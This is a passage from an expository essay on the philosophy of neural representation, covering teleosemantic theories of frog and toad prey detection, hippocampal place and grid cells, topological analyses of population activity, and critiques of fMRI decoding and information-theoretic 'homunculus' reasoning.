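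Millikan looked at the reader, which she called the consumer. She asked, roughly, what has to be true for the reader's response to do the job that selection favoured it for. The frog's snap feeds the frog only if the tongue lands on food. Darkness and movement contribute nothing to the meal, so on her view the firing means something like "food there now", and firing at the pellet is a mistake. An advantage of this answer is that it doesn't depend on what the scientist happened to show the frog. But successful snaps have required many other conditions too. The food had to be within reach and free of poison, and there had to be no heron about to eat the frog. Millikan tried to restrict the list to conditions that help explain how past snaps succeeded, but critics doubt that this leaves a single answer. Even "food" could mean flies, insects, or whatever keeps a frog alive.

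Karen Neander focused on the detector instead, using toads as a main example. She held that a sensory state is about whatever the detecting system was selected to respond to. No part of a toad's visual system responds to nutritional value as such. Its cells respond to size, shape and movement, and a scientist explaining how a toad sorts strips of cardboard needs to describe the content of its perception in those terms. Neander's theory therefore suits physiology better than Millikan's. But it also implies that a toad that snaps at cardboard may have seen it correctly, even though it wasn't food, so what looks like the toad's most obvious error isn't a perceptual error.

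The toad's cells respond to an object by responding to the dark patch it casts on the retina. Selection favoured responding to both, so selection alone doesn't explain why the content is the object and not the patch. Neander proposed a further rule in favour of the more distant cause, but philosophers can reasonably ask whether that rule follows from biology or only gives the answer they wanted.

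Jerry Fodor pressed the general objection in 1990. Where flies and small dark moving things coincide, a frog that catches one also catches the other, so selection rewards it equally under either description. The PhilPapers summary of *teleological accounts of mental content* lists the lack of determinate functions as the main objection to them. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* calls Millikan's proposal one of the two best replies, but reports an apparent consensus that no reply is convincing. Some defenders of teleosemantics now accept that certain contents are indeterminate.

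Accepting this seems reasonable for a frog. We can explain how the fibre comes to fire by referring to a small dark moving thing, and why frogs have such fibres by referring to food, without deciding which of the two is the content. Accepting it for human thoughts would be more worrying, because people can plainly think about flies without thinking about small dark things.

### Narcissistic sensors

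All the candidates so far describe something in front of the frog. *Of Sensory Systems and the 'Aboutness' of Mental States* (Akins, 1996) questioned the assumption that sensory systems exist to report what is there. Its main example is temperature. When something warm touches the skin, a warmth receptor fires in a burst, then settles slightly above its original rate. When the warm object is removed, the receptor stops firing before it recovers. Two different temperatures, on either side of the one at which the receptor fires fastest, can also produce the same steady rate.

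Anyone can notice a result of this at home. If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then move both to a bowl of lukewarm water, the hand from the cold water feels warmer. Both hands are in the same water, so the skin is not a reliable thermometer.

Akins argued that temperature sensors in the skin alert an animal to changes that could harm it, rather than measure temperature exactly. A person whose skin did measure it exactly would still have to work out whether to drop a hot pan. She called such sensors "narcissistic" because their responses concern what matters to the animal and only indirectly the outside world. She also suggested that these systems may not represent anything.

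The philosopher William Bechtel doubts the last step. He compares the receptors with James Watt's governor, a device whose spinning weights reduce the steam supply when an engine runs too fast. One could deny that the weights represent the engine's speed but still say they represent whether it is running too fast or too slow. Similarly, a receptor's activity could represent "too hot for me" in a way that depends on what the skin has just been touching. Bechtel also thinks that a neural state gets its meaning partly from how other mechanisms use it, as a word does from how speakers use it.

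His reply works against the strongest version of Akins's claim. A sensor that is bad at indicating temperature may be good at indicating danger, and it can also be wrong about danger, which is part of what people want from a representation. But the reply makes the content harder to state, because "too hot" depends on a standard set by the animal's body. For the frog, the content might be "something to snap at", which includes the action and avoids choosing between flies and food. Readers who dislike this kind of content can accept Akins's physiology without calling the receptor's signal a representation, since the receptor makes the hand pull away in either case.

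### The frog's world and the physiologist's

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll had made a related point decades earlier. He used the word *Umwelt* for the world as an animal perceives it and acts in it, and his best-known example is the tick. A female tick waits on a branch and drops when it smells butyric acid, which mammals give off. If it lands on something warm, it crawls to a bare patch of skin and bites. On Uexküll's account, the tick's world at that moment contains little more than the smell, the warmth and the skin, even though a zoologist standing nearby sees a deer in a wood.

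In *A clash of Umwelts*, a commentary on Brette, Gomez-Marin (2019) applies this to neuroscience. He says that talk of coding has an anthropomorphic bias, which he sums up as "we can, therefore they must". A scientist who can infer a stimulus from a recording concludes that the animal must infer it too. He warns against relying on an ideal observer outside the animal, and thinks a theory of animal behaviour would help neuroscientists see the problem from the animal's side. Brette agrees, and places the correspondence between stimulus and spikes in the experimenter's Umwelt. For the animal, the spikes are part of its own brain's activity.

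Ewert's experiments stand up to this criticism better than those of Lettvin's team. Lettvin's team tried to take the frog's point of view by showing it things a frog would care about, but then judged for themselves what those things had in common. Ewert used the toads' own reactions to sort the pieces of cardboard, but he still chose which dimensions to vary, and a toad could be sensitive to something that no strip of cardboard has. A researcher who knows that an animal has its own Umwelt still has to find out what is in it by changing things and watching what the animal does.

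### From the moving spot to the snap

The explanation "a convexity detector fired a burst, so the frog snapped" leaves out the steps between the burst and the snap. Lettvin's team recorded from some cells deeper in the tectum, which responded to much larger areas of the scene than the convexity detectors do, but they did not connect those cells' firing to anything a frog does. More of the steps are known in the toad, but there the explanation should start in the tectum rather than the retina, because the same firing of a retinal cell can accompany a square that the toad chases and a bar that it ignores. Ewert reports that the prey-selective cells of the tectum send fibres to the parts of the hindbrain that control the jaw and tongue, and that in freely moving toads their firing rises sharply just before a turn or a snap. An explanation that starts with a burst in these cells can therefore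 continue towards the snap without using the word "prey".

The label "bug" fails outside the pond, since cardboard and dangled meat work as well. "Prey" is better because the toads' own behaviour defines it, but reversing the colours of a stimulus exposes a more specific mistake. When a black strip moves lengthwise across a white background, toads snap at its leading end, which Ewert's group called "head preference". When the strip is white and the background black, they snap at the trailing end and usually miss. Ewert's explanation is that the toads snap where the scene has just gone darker. A black strip darkens the background in front of it, and a white strip uncovers the dark background behind it. The scientists' concept of a "head" therefore matched the toads' target only when the strip was darker than the background.

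The toad turns towards prey-like shapes and not others, so something in it must respond to the difference. Interventions help to show where. After surgeons removed the thalamus, a region deeper in the brain that normally inhibits the tectum, toads turned towards almost anything that moved. Recordings from a single tectal cell before and after a smaller lesion nearby showed that the cell lost its preference for wormlike strips when the toad did. When Ewert electrically stimulated the tectum with no prey present, toads turned, snapped and then cleaned their mouths. This evidence is cruder, because a current cannot isolate the prey-selective cells.

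## Place cells and laboratory coordinates

Ewert could define "prey" by what his toads turned to face. A rat has no comparable behavior that marks its location, so anyone who studies the neuron that fires when the rat is in the north corner has to measure the rat's position separately. That neuron is a place cell. Place cells are common in the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in the brain that also matters for remembering events. John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky first reported them in 1971.

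A cell's place field is the part of the box where it fires. To find it, the experimenter films the rat from above while an electrode records the spikes. Software locates the rat in each frame and gives it two coordinates, *x* and *y*, measured from a corner of the box. The experimenter then divides the floor into small squares and calculates a firing rate for each one:

rate(*x*, *y*) = spikes fired while the rat was in the square ÷ seconds the rat spent there.

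Suppose the rat spends 8 seconds in a square near the north corner, where the cell fires 40 times, and 10 seconds in a square in the middle, where it fires 3 times. The rates are 5 and 0.3 spikes a second. If the experimenter colours each square by its rate, a bright patch, called the place field, appears near the corner. The picture leaves out the order in which the rat visited the squares, which way it was going and what it was doing.

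Two other kinds of cell get their names from similar plots. For a head-direction cell, the experimenter measures the angle of the rat's head relative to the room and plots the firing against that angle. The plot has a single peak, so the cell might fire whenever the rat faces the door, wherever it is standing. Grid cells are in the medial entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input. The experimenter maps their firing as for a place cell, but finds many patches, evenly spaced in a triangular pattern across the floor. The pattern appears only when someone plots the firing from many minutes of wandering on a floor plan, because at any given moment the cell is either firing or not firing.

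The camera supplies *x*, *y* and the angle of the rat's head. No nerve carries these numbers into the rat's brain, but they still predict place-cell firing well. *Topological Schemas of Memory Spaces* cites work that used place-cell firing to reconstruct a rat's path from moment to moment, and other work that found signs of routes the rat had yet to take. Results like these support the idea that the hippocampus contains a "cognitive map". *The hippocampus as a generative model* explains that the psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the term because rats that had explored a maze could work out shortcuts, and new routes when he blocked the old ones. O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel later proposed that the hippocampus holds the map.

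### Place fields for sound

The experimenter's choice of what to plot also limits what the plot can show. In *Mapping of a non-spatial dimension by the hippocampal/entorhinal circuit* (Aronov, Nevers and Tank, 2017), rats performed a task that depended on the pitch of a sound. A rat held down a lever to play a tone that rose from 2 to 22 kilohertz, and earned a reward by letting go after the tone passed 15 kilohertz. The tone rose faster on some trials than on others, so a cell that fired a fixed time after the start would fire at different pitches.

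*Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?*, a critical review, reports that about 40 per cent of the cells recorded in CA1, one region of the hippocampus, were active at some point in the task. Only 5.5 per cent fired at a particular sound frequency, compared with 9.4 per cent in the medial entorhinal cortex. Together, these cells covered the whole range of frequencies, even though the rats only had to recognise the top of the range. Each cell's activity, plotted against frequency, looked very like a place field. *Brain Bases for Navigating Acoustic Features* reports that many of these cells also had ordinary place or grid fields when the rats moved around.

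"Frequency" isn't quite the right label either, because most of the cells did not respond when the experimenters just played the same rising tone to the rat, though they tended to respond somewhat if a reward followed. *The hearing hippocampus* adds that fewer cells were tuned to frequency when the rat still got its reward but no longer controlled the release. The firing seems to depend on the rat's progress through a task, which the sound measured in this case.

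Both main objections are attempts to explain the result in terms of space. The critical review says that the study ignored where the animal was, and that hippocampal cells generally appear to respond to simple sounds when researchers ignore location. This is a reasonable worry, but a rat holding down a lever can move only a little. Those small movements would have to keep pace with the tone to explain a cell that fires at 10 kilohertz on both fast and slow trials. *Brain Bases for Navigating Acoustic Features* suggests instead that pitch has a natural association with height, so that a rising tone is a little like a climb. That might explain why the same cells take part in both tasks, but it would also stretch the meaning of "position" to cover a rat that stays in place while a sound gets higher.

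Buzsáki and Tingley (2018), in *Space and time*, question the use of rulers and clocks to explain neural activity. Researchers compare the activity with measured distances and durations, and a human observer interprets the match. Neural circuits have no access to those instruments and, on this account, compute relative to a rate of change that they define internally. For example, a rat running at half a metre a second reaches the one-metre mark after two seconds. A cell that fires there looks like a distance cell to someone with a tape measure and like a timing cell to someone with a stopwatch. If a second cell always fires after it and a third after that, both observers see the same order. Buzsáki and Tingley propose that the hippocampus generates such sequences, and that observers derive distance and duration by comparing a sequence with a ruler or a clock.

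### A maze learned as a sequence

*Space is a latent sequence* (Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2024) presents a working model based on a version of this idea. A simulated animal receives a sequence of observations and a record of its own moves, but no coordinates. Because different places can look the same, the model has several hidden states, called "clones", for each observation, and learns to choose between them using earlier observations and moves.

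A string of letters shows how this works. Suppose that D sometimes follows A, sometimes B and sometimes C. After A or B, the letter following D is always E, but after C it is F. A model that kept track only of the current letter could not predict what comes after D. This one learns to use one clone of D after A or B, and another after C. In a room, the letters are views of the floor and walls, and the model learns how likely each move is to lead from one clone to another. The activity of clone *i* at step *n* is the probability that the animal is in that state, given everything it has seen and done so far:

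*r*ᵢ(*n*) = *P*(*z*ₙ = *i* | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁),

where *z* is the hidden state, each *x* is an observation and each *a* is a move.

Raju and colleagues' 2022 preprint describes a test in a room of 7 by 7 positions. The animal could step forward or turn left or right, and it saw only a small patch around itself, which gave 117 possible views. After training on 50,000 steps, the model had linked its states into a network matching the room's layout. Each position had four states, one for each direction the animal could face. (Some of the other demonstrations used the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", which amount to a built-in compass.) To plan a route, the model follows the links from its current state to the goal. It never computes a place field, and according to the preprint it has no way to do so.

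The researchers could, because they knew where the simulated animal was. They averaged each clone's activity at each position, as an experimenter does with a real rat, and compared the results with eleven published experiments. These are five of them:

| Experiment | What happened to the place fields | The model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate the cue card on a circular wall | The fields rotate with it | Views are distinctive only in relation to the card |
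| Stretch a square room | Some fields split in two | The same run of views now occurs near both ends |
| Move a landmark | Some cells gain a second field, at the old distance and direction from the landmark's new position | Part of the run of views moves with the landmark |
| Reward the rat after several laps of a track | Some cells fire most on one particular lap | The laps look alike but have different histories |
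| Lock doors between four rooms | The fields stay the same, although the rats change their routes | Few of the runs of views leading to any one place are affected |

The stretched room is the most persuasive case. In the original experiment, by O'Keefe and Neil Burgess in 1996, one half of a split field was active mainly when the rat walked right and the other mainly when it walked left. The rat's position on a floor plan can't explain this, since it is the same in both directions. In the model, a clone that became active after a few steps from the left wall, or from the right one, can now become active in two places, but walking in a given direction produces the necessary history at only one of them. Raju and colleagues point out that a purely geometric model, in which cells respond to the rat's distance from the walls, doesn't explain this directional difference.

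They conclude that many of the unusual cell types reported in the hippocampus may be "artifacts of Euclidean place field mapping". Euclidean geometry is the ordinary geometry of flat floors. If a cell responds to a history of observations but an experimenter plots its firing on a floor plan, the plot will show fields that split, stretch, repeat or depend on direction. Each of these patterns then looks like a new type of cell that needs a new explanation.

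The model does not match the rats in every case. Place fields repeat in both the rats and the model when two identical rooms face the same way, but when one room is turned by 180 degrees, the repetition disappears in rats and persists in the model. Raju and colleagues could remove it by giving the model an external signal for head direction, which suggests that the rats had a sense of direction that the model lacked. Still, one model that reproduces so many results is more convincing than an explanation that needs a special type of cell for each. It would be even more convincing if it correctly predicted something new. The preprint predicts that place fields should be larger in a room with a chequered floor than in one with a random pattern, because the chequered floor looks the same from more places.

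"Sequence" is also an observer's concept, and a modeller has to decide what counts as one observation or one step. However, the model uses its sequences but not the floor plan.

### Which cells fire together

In *Cell Groups Reveal Structure of Stimulus Space*, Curto and Itskov (2008) took a more radical approach, working without a floor plan. They asked how much someone could learn about an environment from place cells' spikes without knowing where any of the place fields were. Knowing which groups of cells fire together was enough to recover the environment's global features, construct a representation of the space that was accurate except for its overall scale, and track the animal's position in it.

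Six imaginary place cells illustrate the principle. Cell A sometimes fires together with B, B with C, C with D, D with E, E with F, and F with A. No other pair does. If we draw a dot for each cell and join the dots of cells that fire together, we get a closed loop. When two place cells fire together, their fields must overlap, so the rat must be in a corridor that loops back to its start. If F and A never fired together, the corridor would have two ends. *The importance of forgetting* describes how researchers have used homology, a tool from topology (the mathematics of loops, holes and connections), to count the obstacles in an arena from spikes alone.

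This method still assumes that the fields have a standard form, although Curto and Itskov did not need to know where the fields were. Suppose that A has a second field on the far side of the box, as cells do in the stretched room, and fires there together with D. The drawing would then join two places that are not next to each other.

In *A Topological Paradigm for Hippocampal Spatial Map Formation Using Persistent Homology*, Dabaghian, Mémoli and colleagues (2012) suggested that the brain itself might rely on such information. They proposed that areas downstream of the hippocampus learn about space mainly from which cells fire together. Simulations in this line of work tested how many place cells an analysis needs, how large their fields can be and how fast they must fire for the analysis to correctly recover how the space is connected. *Spatial representability of neuronal activity* proposes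 using topology to check whether a set of responses is consistent with any single coherent space before anyone looks for firing fields.

Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) analyzed recordings of head-direction cells in mice. If a researcher records *N* cells, their activity at any moment consists of *N* numbers, which define a point in *N*-dimensional space. Over a whole session, the points lay along a closed, one-dimensional ring instead of being scattered throughout that space. The team found the ring without using any measurement of the mouse's head, and position along it matched the direction in which the head was pointing. The ring was the same during REM sleep, when the mouse wasn't turning to face anything.

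Rubin and colleagues (2019) used a similar method to replace the ordinary tuning curve. They plotted each neuron's firing against the state of the whole recorded population, and this "internal tuning curve" revealed cells' tuning to place and head direction before they looked at the animal's movements. The internal structure was similar enough across mice that they could use one mouse's data to decode another's behaviour. In the prefrontal cortex, they found cells whose firing tracked how far the mouse had got through a run, a variable that nobody had thought to plot.

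Gardner and colleagues (2022) recorded many hundreds of grid cells at once in rats. Grid cells come in groups called modules, whose members share the same spacing and orientation but have their patches in different places. If the rat walks exactly one spacing along the pattern in either of two directions, every cell in the module returns to the same level of activity. A surface on which you can return to your starting point in two separate directions is a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Gardner and colleagues found a torus in the activity of a single module, and it persisted in different environments and during sleep.

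The floor of the box is flat and has edges, so a module's activity does not have the same shape as the room. In a box 1.5 metres square, a single module with a spacing of 50 centimetres would be in the same state at about ten places, even though the experimenter gives each place different *x* and *y* coordinates. An analysis that began with those coordinates could easily have hidden this repetition, because it would have treated the places as different from the start.

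### What the ring leaves out

The drawing of the six cells would look the same if they were head-direction cells in an animal turning on the spot, or if they fired at successive stages of a stride or at different times of day. A label-free analysis recovers a shape and shows which states are neighbours, but it doesn't show that the ring stands for heading. Even if someone supplies that fact, the ring has no mark for north. A researcher could relabel every angle *θ* as *θ* + 40°, or as −*θ*, which would exchange left and right turns, without changing the recording. Chaudhuri's team could attach the word "heading" only because a camera had followed the mice while they were awake.

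Lehky and Sereno disagree with Brette about this. They distinguish extrinsic codes from intrinsic ones. Researchers define an extrinsic code, such as a tuning curve, by reference to something outside the brain. An intrinsic code consists of relations between the responses of whole populations. The ring is an example of an intrinsic code, since being neighbours on it is a relation between patterns of firing. Brette replies that the responses only instantiate such relations and the observer notices them, an objection that applies to the ring as well. He adds that a list of a thousand firing rates is no more structured than a single rate, so recording from more cells doesn't solve the problem.

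Brette is right that the drawing of the ring exists only on the scientist's screen, but a neural circuit could respond to the relations it depicts. In a continuous attractor network, a common type of model, each cell excites its neighbours on the ring and inhibits the others. The activity settles into a single bump, and a signal that the head is turning pushes the bump to the next position. The connections between the cells therefore make a distant position harder to reach than a near one, whether or not anybody has drawn the ring. Such a network would produce a ring that persists in sleep, since the wiring doesn't depend on what the animal can see. Lehky and Sereno's intrinsic relations can therefore exist without an observer, but they don't supply the content "north-east". That content has to come from what moves the bump and what the rest of the brain does with it, much as Millikan looked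 to the frog's snap for content.

### Maps in the brain, observed or not

In *Neural Representations Observed*, Thomson and Piccinini (2018) argue that philosophers have been too cautious about such states. They claim that experimenters routinely observe and manipulate neural representations, which are therefore as real as neurons. They give three criteria for a sensory representation: a signal must carry information about something outside the system, similar signals must correspond to similar external states, and the system must use the signals to guide its behaviour. They also require that producing such signals be a function of the system, which allows for mistakes.

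A tuning curve easily meets the first two criteria, so the argument depends mostly on the third. Thomson and Piccinini say that studies using lesions, electrical stimulation and light-activated neurons have shown many times that signals in sensory and motor systems meet it. This is a good case that brains use these signals, but a weaker one that the signals have any particular content, because the appeal to function again leaves open whether the frog's signal represents flies or small dark things. Thomson and Piccinini also say that they don't discuss the representation of space.

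Marco Facchin's reply has the opposite title. Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, considers structural representations, which represent something by sharing its structure, as a road map does. The parts of the map correspond one to one to parts of the terrain, and a relation between parts of the map goes with a relation between parts of the terrain:

*v*ₐ *R* *v*ᵦ → *t*ₐ *R*\* *t*ᵦ.

On a map, for example, if one dot is to the left of another, the first city is west of the second. The resemblance must also guide action, so that a better map makes success more likely. The map has to be usable when the terrain is out of reach, as when someone in Buenos Aires plans a trip to Tokyo, and its user must be able to discover from failures that it is wrong. Such representations appeal to people who want to explain the mind by its physical mechanisms, because the layout that gives a map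 its content also affects its user.

Facchin argues that nobody has found anything in the brain that meets all these conditions. Anatomists can see some resemblances that make no difference to the animal. On one strip of cortex, for example, neighbouring patches respond to touch on neighbouring parts of the body. In 2016, Hartmann and colleagues fitted rats with infrared sensors that stimulated this strip in an order that either matched the body's layout or was scrambled. The rats with a scrambled order learned more slowly but eventually performed just as well. Facchin infers that the spatial layout does not guide the rats' actions, though he notes that the experiment also changed which sensor fed which neurons.

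He accepts that the hippocampus is a harder case. There the relevant relation may be that one cell tends to activate another, and changing that relation would change what the circuit does. He objects instead to the one-to-one correspondence between cells and places. Place cells also respond to smells, touch, the timing of events and recognisable chunks of experience, so he thinks a single cell can't stand for a single place.

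Facchin objects to rings on other grounds. The parts of a map all exist at the same time, but a population of neurons can be in only one state at a time, so the states around the ring never exist together. He sees the ring as a scientist's summary of what the neurons do over a session, not a component of the brain. This leaves his opponents with two options. They can keep explaining behaviour by mechanisms but stop saying that the mechanisms contain maps. Or they can keep talking about neural maps as a convenient way of tracking what the brain does, but give up the claim that the maps are literally parts of it.

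Both objections seem to ask too much of individual cells or states. Comparing two cones can settle what one leaves ambiguous. Similarly, a place cell that also responds to a smell may be part of a pattern across many cells that occurs in only one place. The states of a ring occur one after another, but the connections that produce this sequence are there all the time. Facchin answers that each connection helps to store many different contents, so the correspondence is still not one to one. That may well disqualify the arrangement as a map in his sense, but it doesn't matter much for the homunculus question, because a rat whose brain moves reliably from state to state can find the food whether or not we call the arrangement a map.

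### From the north corner to the food

The explanation in Raju and colleagues' model still works if we replace "the cell signals the north corner" with "state K occurs". Particular moves link K to other states, the model follows those links to the state it reached when it last found food, and the animal makes the moves. None of this requires knowing where K is on the floor plan. Scientists know much less about the steps between a real rat's hippocampus and its legs, and "the rat knows where it is" still stands in for most of them.

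The label "north corner" soon fails outside the original setup. If the experimenter rotates the cue card, the cell fires in the east. It may fire in two places in a longer room, in both of two identical rooms, or mostly on the third lap of a track. It may even fire at a certain pitch when the rat is working a lever. "Heading" is a better label for the ring, as long as the animal is awake. In REM sleep, the activity can still move around the ring, but it no longer tracks the direction of the head.

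In 2020, Robinson and colleagues trained mice in a virtual-reality corridor and used light to activate a small number of place cells that normally fired at locations important to the task. This was enough to bias the mice's behaviour, which is direct evidence that something in the brain responds to place cells. A plot of place fields in the corridor's coordinates was useful to the experimenters for choosing which cells to activate, but the mice responded to the extra spikes without it.

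## Object categories read from brain scans

Robinson's team tested place cells by switching a few on. Researchers can rarely intervene so precisely in a human brain. Much of the evidence about what human visual areas represent therefore comes from decoders trained on brain scans.

The usual kind of scan, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity indirectly, rather than recording spikes. It measures them in small blocks of tissue called voxels. A voxel three millimetres wide in the primary visual cortex (V1) contains roughly 40,000 neurons. Researchers used to average this noisy signal over a whole region. In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues instead compared the patterns across voxels. The patterns distinguished faces even when they left out the fusiform face area, a region that other researchers had described as a specialised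 module for faces. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, use this result to show how much information averaging can hide.

### Training a decoder on faces and houses

Suppose a volunteer in a scanner looks at 80 pictures, half of them faces and half houses. The researcher chooses a region to analyse, and each picture then yields a list of numbers, one for each voxel in the region. As with the head-direction cells, each list is a point in a space of many dimensions, and a linear decoder looks for a flat boundary between the face points and the house points. These invented responses from two voxels show how it works:

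| Picture | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Average | Voxel 1 − voxel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.80 | 0.4 |
| Face | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| House | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.85 | −0.5 |
| House | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.05 | −0.5 |

The difference between the two voxels separates the faces from the houses, though no cut-off on either voxel alone or on their average does. Training might therefore arrive at weights of 1 and −1 and a threshold of 0, in which case the decoder would output "face" whenever *r*₁ − *r*₂ > 0.

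A real region can have hundreds of voxels, and with so many weights, training can fit the boundary to noise. Researchers therefore train the decoder on part of the data and test it on the rest, repeating this until every part has served as the test. Guessing would get about 40 of the 80 pictures right. If the trials were independent, guessing would score 52 or more in only about one in 200 experiments, so the researcher would conclude from such a score that the decoder performs above chance.

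That result shows that the measured patterns differed in some reliable way between trials labelled "face" and trials labelled "house". The difference might be due to the category, but houses also have more straight edges, and faces may hold people's attention better. The same procedure works for stripes at two different angles, with the same limitation. *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information* similarly notes that when an experiment involves only a choice between two alternatives, it can be hard to tell which neural code the brain is using.

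### The decoder's dictum

Many researchers go further and treat a decoder's ability to extract information from patterns of neural activity as strong evidence that the patterns represent that information. Ritchie and colleagues call this inference the "decoder's dictum" and found it, stated or implied, in both individual studies and reviews. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Peter Bandettini, for example, defined decoding as "the reading out of representational content from measured activity".

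There is a reasonable argument for it. If one brain area represents something for another, the second area must be able to extract it. A neuron can plausibly add up weighted inputs, which is all a linear decoder does. So if a linear decoder can tell faces from houses, a neuron receiving the same pattern could too. Researchers reject this inference for more flexible, non-linear decoders, because a sufficiently powerful one could extract almost anything.

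Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear decoders are also "informationally greedy", because they learn to use any difference that improves their score, whether or not the brain uses it. They conclude that the dictum is false, even if representing is just carrying information in a usable format. On their view, decoding alone shows only that information is latent in the patterns.

Higher decoding accuracy doesn't solve the problem. In one fMRI study, a decoder identified the direction of motion with 86 per cent accuracy from V1 but only 65 per cent from the motion area MT and its neighbours. Yet most cells in that area respond to direction, compared with fewer than half in V1. A decoder can also fail when the information is present. Julien Dubois and colleagues could not decode the identity of faces from fMRI of the front part of a macaque's face-processing system, although recordings show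 that single neurons there respond strongly to identity.

Successful decoding is some evidence for a representation, though not strong evidence, and Ritchie and colleagues accept that it can support a case built on other findings. They also approve of using decoding to investigate a different question. In one study, people saw objects away from the centre of their gaze, and a decoder could identify the objects' shapes from activity in the part of V1 that handles the centre. The researchers took this as a sign of feedback from later areas, not as a discovery about what V1 represents.

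### Stripes in the visual cortex

Researchers still disagree about why one of the best-known decoding results works. In 2005 Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong decoded the orientation of stripes from V1, where neurons tuned to similar orientations cluster in columns. In humans these columns are only about two millimetres across, so a typical voxel should contain neurons tuned to many orientations and respond about equally to all of them. Kamitani and Tong found that some voxels had a slight bias, and that combining many weak biases was enough to decode the orientation. They attributed the biases to voxels sampling the columns unevenly.

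In 2011 Jeremy Freeman and colleagues gave a different explanation in "Orientation decoding depends on maps, not columns". V1 contains a map of the visual field, and each part of the map responds slightly more to lines that point towards the centre of gaze. Horizontal stripes therefore produce stronger responses in the parts of the map for the left and right of the scene, and vertical stripes in the parts for above and below. A decoder could use this coarse pattern without any signal from the columns.

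Researchers can test this with spirals. Two spirals that wind in opposite directions can cross every line from the centre at the same angle, so a preference for lines pointing to the centre would not distinguish them. Freeman's group reported in 2013 that human visual cortex has coarse biases for spirals too. In the same year, Arjen Alink and colleagues reported that orientation decoding does not require global maps. Others suggested that the decoder relies on the edges of the striped patch, but Wardle, Ritchie and colleagues found in 2017 that edges are not needed to explain the result.

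Everyone in this dispute agrees that V1 responds to orientation, so the decoder's label is correct. But if Freeman is right, the decoder gets that label from a different feature of V1 than the columns physiologists had in mind. Under either explanation, the decoder often combines voxels from all of V1, while each cell in V2, the next visual area, takes input from only a small part of it. A single V2 cell therefore could not compute the decoder's sum, although cells in later areas, which cover more of the scene, might.

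### Sender, channel and receiver

This point about V2 comes from *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016), which bases its argument on Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication. In Shannon's scheme, a transmitter turns a message into a signal, the signal travels along a channel where noise may distort it, and a receiver turns it back into a message. In a telegraph, the key is the transmitter, the wire is the channel, and the equipment at the other end is the receiver.

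De-Wit and colleagues argue that a physical signal counts as information only in relation to a receiver. Suppose a thermostat sends current along a wire to a heater. One kind of heater stays on while the current flows, and another switches on or off with each pulse. We can't predict what the current will do by measuring it unless we also know which heater is connected. Similarly, an encrypted message looks like noise to anyone without the key.

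Much brain imaging, they say, measures what a scientist can work out from brain activity ("experimenter-as-receiver"), when the important question is what the rest of the brain can do with it ("cortex-as-receiver"). Maps in the visual cortex show how the two can differ. DF, a patient with brain damage, has a map in V1 from which an outside observer could work out where objects are in relation to each other, but she is severely impaired at judging those relations herself. Another patient, AG, has roughly normal maps but is unable to see much of the visual field. These cases show that a scientist can read a position from a brain whose owner can't report it. They don't show that the maps are useless, since the damage may lie in whatever normally reads them.

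Sometimes the experimenter is the right receiver. A doctor who scans an unresponsive patient for signs of consciousness wants to learn from the brain activity, and can do so whether or not the patient's brain uses the pattern the doctor detects.

### Nizami's missing observer

Shannon's theory also measures how much a received signal reveals about what was sent. For a decoder, the measure is

*I* = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))],

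where *x* is the picture, *y* is the decoder's answer, and the sum covers every combination of the two. If faces and houses are equally common and the decoder gets 75 per cent of each right, *I* is about 0.19 bits, compared with 1 bit for a perfect decoder.

To calculate this, someone has to know which pictures appeared, what the answers were and how often each combination occurs. Brette notes in *On the notion of information in neuroscience* that only an external observer can see both the inputs and the outputs in this way.

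In *Homunculus strides again*, Nizami makes the stronger claim that Shannon left the observer out of his own diagram, and that neuroscientists then put a homunculus in the observer's place. Their experiments have stimuli at one end and spikes at the other, but nothing in the animal that turns the spikes back into the original message, so, he says, they imagined an inner being who does. His main evidence is *Spikes* (1997), an influential book in which Fred Rieke and colleagues write, "If we understand the code, we can function as the homunculus." Nizami concludes that calculations of "information transmitted" measure, at best, how well neuroscientists can tell the stimuli apart using the animal's neurons.

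He is right that the number depends on an observer's knowledge, including the probabilities that the experimenter chose. But calculating information is different from using it. A heater can respond to a current with no record of how often the current flows. A receiver also doesn't have to reverse what the transmitter did. Shannon wrote only that it "ordinarily" does so, and he allowed the destination to be a person or a thing. Rieke and colleagues may also have meant their homunculus only as a way of asking what could be learned from the spikes.

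Nizami finds it absurd that many studies estimate that a single neuron conveys less than one bit per stimulus, which is too little to distinguish light from dark reliably. This estimate would be absurd only if an animal relied on one neuron, but a brain can compare many, as it does with cones.

De-Wit and colleagues accept a milder version of his charge. They say that researchers have often replaced the homunculus with an external experimenter when they needed a theory of how the brain processes information. They propose identifying an actual receiver, such as V2, and finding out which features of the incoming activity affect it.

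### An observer who knows the experiment

Scientists often judge a neural signal by what an ideal observer could infer from it. Given a response *r*, the ideal observer chooses the stimulus *x* that maximizes *p*(*r* | *x*) × *p*(*x*). If the probabilities are correct, no other method makes fewer errors.

Brette illustrates the problem with a brainstem neuron that is sensitive to the delay between a sound's arrival at one ear and at the other. As with the cone, an experimenter can use a tuning curve to infer the delay from a spike count. But the decoder relies on facts that only the experimenter has. For example, the experimenter knows when the sound came, and so which spikes to count. The experimenter also knows that the sound was the same each time, and so can average over repetitions. Averaging 50 independent responses makes the random error about seven times smaller, but an animal that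 hears a twig snap once has no repetitions to average.

The decoder for faces and houses gets similar help, because the researcher supplies the time each picture appeared and the fact that every picture was one or the other. In EEG studies, researchers often go further and average the electrical responses to many presentations. De-Wit and colleagues point out that the participant's brain never has access to that average. They also cite work suggesting that some late features of the average result from combining waves that travelled in different directions on different trials.

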